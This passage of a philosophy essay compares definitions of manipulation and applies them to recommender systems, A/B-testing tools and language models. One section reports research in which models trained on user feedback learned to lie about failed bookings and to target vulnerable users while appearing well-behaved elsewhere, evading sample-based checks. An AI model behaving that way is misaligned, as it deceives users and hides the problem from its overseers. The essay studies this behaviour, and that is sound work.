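A weaker claim is that hidden influence is always manipulation, even if some manipulation is open. Alan Strudler proposes something like this as a "sufficient even though not exhaustive" characterisation. Two more of Barnhill's cases count against it. In one, a homeowner bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, because the smell will make them more inclined to make an offer. In the other, a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window to attract passers-by. Barnhill thinks the homeowner manipulates people and the bakery doesn't. Yet the smell is about equally easy to notice in both cases, and its effect about equally easy to overlook, so hiddenness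 does not explain the difference. A better explanation is that the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy cookies but a bad reason to buy a house.

### Trickery

Trickery accounts build on this thought, and the narrowest of them tie manipulation to deception. Robert Goodin's 1980 test is whether an interference is deceptive and goes against what the person would presumably want. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle treats deception as only one kind of manipulation. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, with norms that determine the ideal setting of each, and defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms".

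Each lever has its own norms. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to her situation. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance.

Shakespeare's Iago uses more than one of these levers. He wants Othello to think that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful with Cassio, and Noggle stresses how much Iago achieves by insinuation. Once Othello is suspicious, he treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, which he would not normally do. Iago then plays on his jealousy and anger until Othello murders Desdemona. Othello ends up with a false belief, misdirected attention and a rage that nothing in the real situation warrants, so a definition of manipulation that covered only lies would miss most of what Iago does.

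Noggle's example of a faulty desire comes from a story about B. F. Skinner. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. If this really was conditioning, the students gave him a desire to move without making him believe he had a reason to. Noggle does not think conditioning is always manipulative, though. He thinks this depends on the desires someone is trying to produce, not on the technique. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own judgment is providing therapy.

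This gives trickery accounts a large advantage over the idea that some techniques are manipulative in themselves. Barnhill compares the holiday case, in which Mike guilt-trips Janice, with one in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer and Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. He is just as repetitive and makes her feel just as guilty, but few people would call this manipulation. Mike thinks Janice's guilt about the embezzlement is appropriate, whereas Barnhill asks us to suppose that he thinks her guilt in the holiday case is excessive.

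On Claudia Mills's narrower account, manipulators change what someone believes or wants by knowingly passing off bad reasons as good ones, or unsound arguments as sound ones. This fits misleading political speeches well, but the owner of the house offers no reason when he bakes cookies. Noggle similarly objects that people who play on our emotions are frustrating partly because they have stopped offering reasons at all.

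Gorin thinks Mills's account also conflicts with her claim that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, since such manipulators will use good reasons whenever those work better. In his example, Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an egregious lie in two months. He spends those months earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks this person was manipulating you the whole time, though he never gave you a bad reason. The case resembles the system that shows shoppers an accurate review for as long as the review sells more shoes.

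Noggle's version of the trickery account can probably handle Trust Me. The adviser wanted you to believe that you could safely trust him, and he expected that belief to be false when it mattered. Gorin points out that trusting him was in fact reasonable, since he never got to tell the lie, but Noggle's definition depends on what the adviser thought he was doing. The shoe seller is a harder case because its reviews are accurate and it may not be preparing any later deception. A trickery account therefore seems to imply that the seller is not manipulating anyone until it brings back the countdown clock.

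Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. Suppose Mike secretly gives Janice ecstasy to make her more agreeable. Her emotions fall short of the ideal, but Barnhill would not call drugging someone manipulation, so she requires the influence on a person's beliefs, desires or emotions to be direct. She also excludes simple lies, which Noggle includes. In another fictional case, Karl Rove tells President Bush that approving torture and invading Iraq will help him win re-election. Rove encourages a shocking degree of self-interest, but this sounds more like political advice than manipulation. Barnhill therefore adds that the person must fall short of the ideal in ways that are typically against her self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. These changes bring the definition closer to how people talk but make it less clear what unifies it, and Barnhill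 admits that readers might find the exclusion of lying ad hoc.

### Whose standards decide what is faulty

Iago knows that Desdemona is faithful, so Othello's jealousy is misplaced both in fact and in Iago's opinion. The two standards give different results when the influencer is sincerely wrong.

Noggle would judge whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. He wants to treat manipulation like lying, where a person lies by asserting what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. If the standards were not the influencer's own, he argues, someone who passes on what he takes to be true and relevant information might be acting manipulatively without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it. He also doubts that there is an objective standard for such things as how angry someone should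 be.

Noggle's view has the uncomfortable result that a racist who sincerely believes his neighbours are dangerous, and frightens other people about them, does not manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this, and thinks the sincere racist may be even worse than a cynic who only pretends to be racist, but for a different reason. Gillian Brock asked him about an advertiser who uses non-rational methods and sincerely believes in the product. Noggle replied that such a person, if there are any, is not manipulating anyone, just as an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat is not lying.

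Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein, by contrast, favour an objective standard, which depends on whether the beliefs, emotions or reasons really are faulty. By that standard, the racist does manipulate his listeners. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her own wording also varies. Her draft definition refers to the manipulator's ideals, but the version she published in 2014 refers to ideals without specifying whose.

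Part of the dispute may come from confusing what it is to act manipulatively with what it is to be manipulated. Noggle says he is defining the first. The influencer's own standards seem important for deciding whom to blame, but they matter less for protecting people, because someone frightened by a sincere racist is no better off than someone frightened by a cynic.

Noggle's definition judges influence by the manipulator's own ideals, and Gorin argues that it therefore can't cover manipulators who get people to behave as the manipulator thinks they should. In one of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine until a nurse, who thinks he should take it, asks flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" But Noggle's definition is about beliefs, desires and emotions, not behaviour. The nurse presumably thinks that wanting to please her is a poor reason for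 taking heart medicine. If so, she has moved the patient's desires away from what she considers ideal, and her influence still counts as manipulation under Noggle's definition.

### Pressure

Emotional blackmail is a more serious problem for trickery accounts because it can work without any obvious false belief or misplaced emotion. If Irving threatens to sulk unless Tonya does X, she may rightly believe him and decide that doing Y instead isn't worth a week of sulking.

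Noggle's 1996 paper considers a case in which Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing the restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. This works if the sulking makes Gretel feel that his preference really matters more tonight, but not if she simply wants a pleasant evening and thinks he is being childish.

Pressure accounts start from cases that fall between rational persuasion and coercion. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug, but he is intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This isn't rational persuasion, and it isn't coercion either, because the patient could have refused without overwhelming difficulty. Faden, Beauchamp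 and King call such cases manipulation, which suggests a scale of increasing pressure from rational persuasion through manipulation to coercion.

Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation, though not necessary. Iago and Ms Jackson's doctor are counterexamples only to the stronger claim that all manipulation involves pressure. Iago tricks Othello without imposing any penalty on him for refusing to be jealous, and the doctor doesn't press Ms Jackson to do anything.

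It is doubtful that all pressure is manipulation. Library fines put pressure on people to return books on time, but hardly anyone would call them manipulative. Barnhill describes a case in which you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and the stranger glares and tells you to let go or you'll be sorry. You don't think he will hurt you, but you let go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation, and follows Goodin in thinking that manipulation undermines people's resistance while intimidation overcomes it.

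Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's definition handles the example of library fines better. They say an attempt at influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince someone in good faith, and instead puts calculated pressure on "the manipulable features" of that person's motivation. A fine works on people's ordinary wish to keep their money, which doesn't seem like a manipulable feature in the relevant sense. But it is hard to say what that sense is without already knowing what manipulation is.

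### Either trickery or pressure

Trickery and pressure accounts fail on opposite cases, so one could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. He first proposed that people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence his behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

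In Rudinow's example, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she admits it immediately. She hides nothing and doesn't deceive him, but she is playing on what people commonly regard as a weakness, and Rudinow's definition explains why the man might be right.

The definition also excludes the library fine, as long as wanting to keep one's money isn't a weakness. It is less clear whether some other traits count as weaknesses. Barnhill notes that guilt trips can exploit neurosis or low self-esteem, but also tender-heartedness, which is usually a good quality. She suggests that a normally harmless trait can be a "contextual weakness" when it is a liability in a particular situation. This helps the definition cover guilt trips that exploit tender-heartedness, but almost any trait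 is a liability in some situation, so the notion can easily become too broad.

A deeper complaint is that joining two such different things with "or" does not explain why one word covers both. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. Manipulators do often combine the two, for example by applying peer pressure and exaggerating how much the peers will disapprove. But manipulation doesn't need both, since peer pressure can work without exaggeration and misdirection without pressure.

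Cases of manipulation may have no unifying feature. Felicia Ackerman argues that no single condition is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Cohen builds on this, holding that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest cases, in which it seems apt to describe the manipulator as operating a person like a mechanism. Features such as exploiting a vulnerability or lacking transparency strengthen the resemblance, but none is decisive. This view fits the varied examples of manipulation better than any strict definition does, but it helps much less with disputed cases. If the boundary really is vague, though, a definition that settled every dispute would be misleading.

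### Manipulation as inducing a mistake

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that trickery and manipulative pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery aims to give the target a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target makes the mistake of akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgment about what it would be best to do. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes.

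The teenager who nags for a phone shows how this could work. Suppose the parent thinks that buying the phone is a bad idea and that it would be better to put up with the nagging until it stops. The parent has no false beliefs about the phone or the teenager. But the nagging is happening now, and on the fifth evening the parent gives in against their better judgment. The teenager has gotten the parent to make a mistake about what to do, unlike Iago, who gets Othello to make a mistake about Desdemona.

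The account depends on the claim about akrasia, and Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether that claim will convince people. He refers readers to Cohen's book. The claim may fail in Tonya's case. If she only slightly prefers Y and Irving is going to nag her for a month, giving in may be sensible, and she would then be acting on her best judgment rather than from weakness of will.

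Noggle could reply that Irving hasn't manipulated Tonya in that case. He has made doing Y less appealing, much as the library raises the price of keeping a book, and she has decided that Y isn't worth the nagging. This reply is consistent, but the same month of nagging would then be manipulation only if Tonya misjudged the value of peace and quiet, even slightly. Irving may not know or care whether she did. The 2020 paper goes by what the influencer attempts, but that would not obviously help, because Irving may just want her to do X, whether or not she makes a mistake.

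The mistake account's claim that yielding to manipulative pressure is always weakness of will is most doubtful when the pressure is strong. Someone whose partner threatens to leave over a small disagreement may give in because they correctly judge that the relationship matters more. This looks like a clear case of emotional blackmail, and it would be odd if the victim's good judgment made it something else. The mistake account may still be right about trickery and a good deal of nagging.

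### Four influences compared

The definitions classify even simple cases differently. The table below applies them to four cases: a graphic but accurate health warning that causes fear in proportion to the danger, among smokers who already know the facts; Mike's guilt trip about Brazil, which Janice sees through; the doctor's choice to say "10 per cent do not survive"; and the "Drink Coke" message, assuming it works as well as popular accounts suggest.

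The picture warning on cigarette packets does not count as pressure, because smoking is dangerous with or without it. The subliminal message is surprisingly difficult for Noggle's 1996 account, because an advertiser who sincerely thinks people ought to want Coke isn't trying to move their desires away from the ideal, however sneaky his method. The 2025 definition gives a firmer answer if a choice caused by an unnoticed flash of words involves a mistake in the process of choosing, which seems plausible. Mike's guilt trip is a mistake case, assuming Janice's guilt really is excessive.

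| Definition | Frightening true warning | Open guilt trip | Framing effect | Subliminal message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason completely | No | No | No | Yes |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes, unless fear can be a rational response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the advertiser thinks the desire is faulty |
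| Pressure short of coercion | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deception or playing on a supposed weakness | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the bias is a weakness | Yes, if being open to such messages is a weakness |
| Induces a mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

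## Definitions of manipulation tested on systems without intentions

Most definitions of manipulation describe a person trying to do something to someone else, so they are harder to apply to software that tries many things and keeps whatever works. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) uses the designer Harry Brignull's everyday example of A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. Some tools now install the winning version automatically.

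Suppose the owner of an online newspaper uses a tool that writes and tests different versions of its web pages, and sets it to keep as many subscribers as possible. After a month, the tool selects a version that requires nine clicks to cancel a subscription. Designers call this a roach motel, because the subscription is easy to start and hard to cancel. The owner has never looked at the page. Readers who give up halfway have as much reason to complain as if she had designed it herself, but it isn't obvious who has manipulated them, or whether anyone has.

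### Intention, recklessness and unconscious motives

One answer is that nobody manipulated the readers. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence and require it to be intentional, and the owner intended only to keep her subscribers. On this view, the readers are victims of bad design or perhaps negligence, and only people who can answer for their actions can be accused of manipulation. But the tool kept this page because the page wears readers down, and accidents don't usually happen that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people will probably find the answer unappealing.

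Definitions that strictly require intention may also exclude some manipulation by human beings. Young children sometimes seem to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron therefore argues that it is enough for someone to aim to get another person to do what she wants and to be reckless about how she does it, even if she is unaware of having that aim.

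Kate Manne uses the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne thinks that Joan manipulates them anyway, and later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation needs a conscious plan can deny that Joan's presents are manipulative, but that seems a little strained if the purpose of the presents is to cause guilt.

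Baron's view gives a sensible result if the newspaper owner knows that these tools often settle on such pages and doesn't check. She is then reckless, and she manipulates her readers through the tool. But if hers is the first tool of its kind and nobody could have foreseen the result, she isn't reckless, so on Baron's view there is no manipulation, even though the page affects her readers in exactly the same way. Manne's example doesn't help here, because it still involves a person with a motive, even if the motive is unconscious.

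### Influence selected for its effect

Jessica Pepp and three fellow philosophers think that an algorithm can itself be the manipulator. They summarise their view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), which imagines an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend interesting videos and advertisements. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, and others are repelled but can't stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this.

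Pepp and her colleagues want to say that the algorithm manipulates these viewers, so they need a definition that doesn't require intentions. They can't count every influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making as manipulation, because that would include cases like Daniel's. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and suddenly he wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced his desires by bypassing his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him.

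They solve this by adding a condition about why the influence is there. A feature manipulates people only if its tendency to bypass their decision-making partly explains its presence. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. The propaganda does, because it is in the feed partly as a result of getting people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. The nine-click page also meets the condition, since the tool would have dropped it if readers had cancelled anyway.

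This kind of explanation resembles natural selection, and it may cover too much for that reason. A baby's cry presumably evolved because it gets adults to respond before they have thought about it, but few people would say that a newborn manipulates its parents. Pepp and colleagues could reply that a cry doesn't really bypass the parents' reasoning, since it signals that the baby needs something. Their definition then depends on what counts as bypassing, which was already hard to define in human cases. Even the horrified viewer may be reasoning, if badly, that he ought to know what these people are planning.

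The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Pepp and her colleagues among those who think that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do, along with Sven Nyholm, who writes of "manipulation-like" influences. Pepp and her colleagues go further in their own summary, where they write that calling technologies manipulative need not be metaphorical or imprecise. The looser view is easier to defend. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that chatbots invite people to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, even when those people don't believe that the system understands anything. This could explain why the word "manipulates" comes so naturally, without making it literally true. It doesn't explain the newspaper case well, though, because nobody experiences a cancellation page as an agent.

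It is unclear how much depends on which view is right. Pepp and colleagues conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before they release a potential manipulator, so calling the algorithm the manipulator need not excuse the company. Similarly, when a dog bites someone, its owner may be responsible without having wanted it to happen.

### Klenk's indifference view and an honest teacher

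Michael Klenk has a different intention-free view, which he developed in stages. The 2022 paper *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* still defines manipulation in terms of aims. Someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if

1. she aims for that person to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
2. she disregards whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

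A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't revealed any reasons, though she need not consciously think this. She may still care a lot whether the reasons exist. For example, parents who trick a toddler into wearing a coat know that it is cold outside, but they count as manipulators because they didn't choose the trick to show the child that it is cold. Klenk suspects that this sort of manipulation is often permissible.

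In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaces aims with functions so that the definition can cover software. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching. Showing viewers a reason to watch a particular video plays no part in why the feature offers it, so the feature is manipulative whatever its engineers intended. The newspaper's page is manipulative in the same way. So is the shoe seller's system, even when it shows an accurate review, because it does so only while the review sells more shoes than the countdown clock.

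Klenk's view is harder to defend in the case of an honest teacher who doesn't care whether her method reveals reasons. Suppose Ms Hale wants her pupils to believe Pythagoras's theorem because inspectors will test them on it. She shows them a correct proof because classes that see the proof get better marks, but she would have them chant the theorem if that worked better. On Klenk's view, she is manipulating her pupils, even though they learn why the theorem is true.

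Klenk handles a nearby case well. A teacher who wants her pupils to understand a theorem, but prepares badly and muddles the proof, is not a manipulator, because she chose the proof to show them why the theorem is true. Klenk first called his view "carelessness" but renamed it "indifference" because readers pictured lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan carefully. Ms Hale, however, is indifferent in exactly his sense.

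Klenk could accept that Ms Hale counts as manipulative. He thinks that a politician who gives voters good arguments only because good arguments win elections is still acting manipulatively, and Ms Hale is much like that politician. He also acknowledges that his definition covers a great many ordinary sales, but he doesn't see this as a problem, because he doesn't intend "manipulative" as a criticism. However, if the word applies to Ms Hale, the newspaper owner learns very little when someone tells her that her page is manipulative. Klenk's definition may even cover some coercion, since a robber also picks whatever method works, and in that case it no longer describes something between persuasion and coercion.

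A better reply is that Ms Hale acts manipulatively but her pupils are not manipulated. Klenk distinguishes the two, and his chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains. It is hard to see how an injustice could explain the pupils' belief in Pythagoras's theorem. However, to find out whether the newspaper's readers were manipulated, we now need to know whether the page treated them unjustly, which is roughly what we hoped the concept of manipulation would help us find out.

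The version based on functions suggests another solution. Suppose Ms Hale's school requires proofs because they show pupils why theorems are true. Her lesson then has that function even if she cares little about it. Similarly, the health service's rule against untruthful letters explains why all six of its vaccination letters are truthful, while response rates explain why one of them won. Klenk's view leaves open how much of the explanation must be about reasons, and the explanation for most well-behaved commercial software will probably be mixed in this way.

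To apply his definition, Klenk suggests asking whether the designers would have done the same thing even if it gave users no reasons. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends its users messages called "Mindful Moments". If the company would have sent them even if they gave nobody a reason to be mindful, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's paper instead calls them manipulative if the company would not have sent them, which looks like a slip because it contradicts his definition.) For generative AI, Klenk proposes comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of indifference.

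He also sees a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative, which would make the definition useless for telling good uses from bad ones. The 2022 paper came close to that conclusion, arguing that most AI systems can't comprehend causes, let alone reasons. That argument is weaker now that language models routinely explain proofs and find mistakes in people's reasoning. But a system that can give reasons may still choose its words for some other purpose, as Ms Hale does.

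### Operating people like machines

Cohen can avoid choosing between these conditions, since he offers no strict definition, only the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. He calls this "mechanification", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make the metaphor more or less apt:

- the influencer intends to influence the person in this mechanical way
- the influence works by getting into the person's head
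- it exploits the person's psychological vulnerabilities
- it is not transparent
- it has effects that the person doesn't want
- it differs from what people would expect in the situation.

A lack of intention therefore counts against calling software manipulative but doesn't settle the matter. The nine-click page exploits readers' impatience and has a result they don't want, but it hardly affects their thinking. The imaginary Instagram algorithm does, so it is closer to the clearest cases of manipulation. In examples like these, it seems right to treat manipulation as a matter of degree. The last feature is more awkward, because it makes the newspaper's page a little less manipulative once everyone expects cancelling a subscription to be maddening, even though the page works just as it did before.

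The metaphor may also fit software too easily. An optimising program adjusts what it can control until some measurement rises, and in that sense it treats a user much as a thermostat treats a boiler. If this is enough for mechanification, a program that chooses maths exercises for a student manipulates her too. Otherwise, manipulation has to be identified mainly by the listed features, and it is less clear what the metaphor adds.

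### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Engineers who want to prevent manipulation need something they can measure. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ, without offering their own definition, and consider how to measure each axis.

An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training maximises. If a path runs from the system's decisions through the user's preferences to that quantity, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. The system may not act on this incentive, for example because it had too little training to learn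 how. Which nodes to include is also often unclear, since a person's beliefs and preferences aren't neatly separated.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a less demanding sense than Baron or Manne. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this makes no claim about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for its safety. The intent axis is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from flukes. Kenton and others propose measuring intent by changing how the system's actions affect the world and seeing whether the system adapts. Other proposals require knowing what the system expects to happen, which researchers often can't determine from a trained model.

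Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. The designers may not know how it works either. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, while people who know and don't accept it are being coerced. But someone who sees through a guilt trip and resents it has not accepted it, and usually isn't being coerced either, because they have an acceptable alternative to giving in.

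Judging whether a system has harmed a user requires a comparison. A change in her over the past year does not necessarily mean harm, since people change anyway and a good news service should change their beliefs. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how she would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean random recommendations, a chronological list, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer. If she would have become more politically extreme without the recommender, researchers must also decide whether that outcome is a suitable standard for judging it.

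### How counting clicks can reshape a user

An invented example shows how the period over which a system counts clicks can create an incentive to change people. Each time a user visits, a recommender can show her item A or item B. She clicks A with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks B with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing raises this by 0.05 until it reaches 0.8. The expected number of clicks is the sum of the click probabilities for the items shown.

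| Number of showings | Chance of a click on B at the last showing | Expected clicks if the system always shows B | Expected clicks if it always shows A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 6.20 | 5.00 |

A system that maximises clicks on a single visit will show A. A system that maximises clicks over ten visits will show B every time, because that yields 6.2 clicks, while showing A every time yields 5.0 and mixing the two yields fewer than 6.2. By the end, the user is twice as likely to click B as she was at the start. The system's only objective was to get clicks, and making her more likely to click B was the best way to get them.

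The incentive depends on how much the system can change her. If B's probability could rise only to 0.5, ten showings would bring 4.85 expected clicks, and the system would keep showing A however far ahead it planned. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that systems with little power over people have little incentive to change them, and that longer horizons give a system more opportunities for manipulation. They reported in 2023 that several large platforms seemed to be considering a switch to maximising long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. The switch might well reduce clickbait while creating the incentive shown in the table.

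Kenton's test for intent works well here. Suppose the engineers hold the probability of a click on B at 0.4, so that showing B no longer changes the user. If the ten-visit system goes back to A, it was showing B because of how B changed her. A short-sighted system can also come to favour B by luck. If it sometimes experiments and happens to show B three times, the chance of a click on B rises to 0.55. Once the system's estimates reflect this, B is the better choice even for a single visit, and the system will keep showing it. The intent axis distinguishes this system from the one that planned ahead, although both leave the user with the same new habit.

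One remedy Carroll and colleagues discuss is to make the system plan as if its choices had no effect on the user. It would then predict 4.0 clicks from ten showings of B and 5.0 from A, and choose A. But suppose B is algebra, a click is a correct answer, and the rising probability of a click means the student is learning. The arithmetic is the same, and the remedy would produce a tutor that never teaches algebra. We therefore can't tell from the numbers whether the system manipulates anyone. That depends on what changes in the user, and perhaps on whether she had any reason to change.

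Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give reasons to doubt that the user's original preference for A should decide the matter. They review decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they act. For example, people often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak or uncertain. A user who clicks one item half the time and another slightly less often may have had no settled preference for the system to override. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should consider how a system changes people's preferences over time, instead of treating those preferences as fixed and trying to satisfy them.

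Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform might ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. An advantage is that this relies on what users say they want. But their answers depend on how the platform frames the question, and a platform that earns money from attention has an interest in framing it in its own favour.

### What training has produced

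For language models, the corresponding worry is training on people's approval. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues noted that a model can earn approval by sounding authoritative when it is wrong, but they had little direct evidence of manipulation arising this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

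The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval. Some told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and some encouraged users in harmful habits. In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a random sample of conversations would have shown very little wrong. Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

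These models were much weaker than current ones, and the researchers had made the simulated users susceptible. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce when some users are susceptible, but not how many real users are. It is still useful for the conceptual dispute, because nobody wanted the models to mislead anyone, yet they did so, mostly where it earned approval. That pattern is hard to describe as an accident, and it is close to what Pepp and her colleagues require.

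In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied when a language model will try to persuade people unprompted. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity towards a character trait while it runs, didn't reliably make models more inclined to do this. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, did. A model fine-tuned only on persuasion about benign topics also became more inclined to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones.

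A model inclined to persuade is not necessarily inclined to manipulate, since it could argue for something harmful with reasons it presents honestly. But suppose such a model did start using guilt trips on harmful topics. It would have learned them by imitating examples, without being rewarded for their effect on users. Since their effect on these users would not explain why the model uses them, it is unclear whether the guilt trips would meet the condition that Pepp and her colleagues add to exclude Daniel's stranger. Klenk's version based on functions has a similar difficulty, because someone would first have to say what function the guilt trips have. That function might come from the people who wrote the original examples and wanted them to be persuasive, but they were writing about something else.

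## Persuading people and arranging their situation

A language model's guilt trip works on what people think and feel, while a nine-click cancellation page mostly makes it harder to leave. Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper on manipulation describes a man who uses both approaches. Smith goes to a psychiatric clinic, tells the admitting officer that he has had another terrible fight with his wife, and says he will end up in hospital or jail unless the officer admits him. The officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with the police, who say they have talked him down. They suggest keeping him overnight, and the officer admits him.

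Noggle quotes this passage from Rudinow's paper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the person at the clinic is a psychiatrist, and her hospital's rules require her to admit Smith once the police ask.

The police act on the false belief that Smith is suicidal. If they had known about his plan, they would presumably have sent him home. The admitting officer knows about the plan because Smith told her, and she gives in because she can no longer realistically refuse. Rudinow thought it intuitively beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the officer and the police. If he is right about the officer, people can manipulate someone even after announcing exactly how they will do it. The case is also close to coercion, but the officer gives in only after Smith has carried out his threat and the police are standing at her desk.

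### Changing the mind or the situation

The sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman had already distinguished "psychic" from "environmental" manipulation in 1973. In their terms, Smith manipulates the police psychically and the officer environmentally. Claudia Mills agrees that there are two general strategies for getting someone to do something. One is to change the external features of the person's choice, such as which options exist and what the person must give up for each. The other is to change how the person sees and weighs those features. But she reserves "manipulation" for some morally problematic uses of the second strategy, so on her usage Smith manipulates the police but not the officer.

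Mills's usage makes it easier to say what cases of manipulation have in common. She thinks manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Smith gave the officer a good reason to admit him, so he didn't manipulate the officer in her sense. But people often do call gaming a system manipulation. I don't think it matters much which usage we choose here, because the officer has a legitimate complaint either way. Smith exploited a procedure meant for people in danger, and he did it to get a bed that the clinic had decided he didn't need.

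Noggle compares the two strategies to a trick and a trap. A trap removes options a person used to have, while a trick gets someone to choose one option without removing the others. Traps often need tricks to work, since people avoid a trap they can see. Smith, for example, had to fool the police before he could corner the officer.

### Riker and the order of votes

The political scientist William Riker studied traps of this kind in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He called the technique "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". In one of his cases, the chairperson of an aviation club arranges the votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite wins.

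A simplified, invented version shows how this can work. Suppose the club is choosing between planes A, B and C, and its members fall into three equal groups:

- one group prefers A to B and B to C
- another prefers B to C and C to A
- the last prefers C to A and A to B.

A club is choosing one of three planes, A, B and C. It votes on two at a time and drops the loser. Two thirds of the members prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The plane left out of the first vote always wins. If the club starts with A and B, for example, A wins and then loses to C. The chairperson can therefore get whichever plane he likes by leaving it out of the first vote, even though every member votes honestly and nobody believes anything false.

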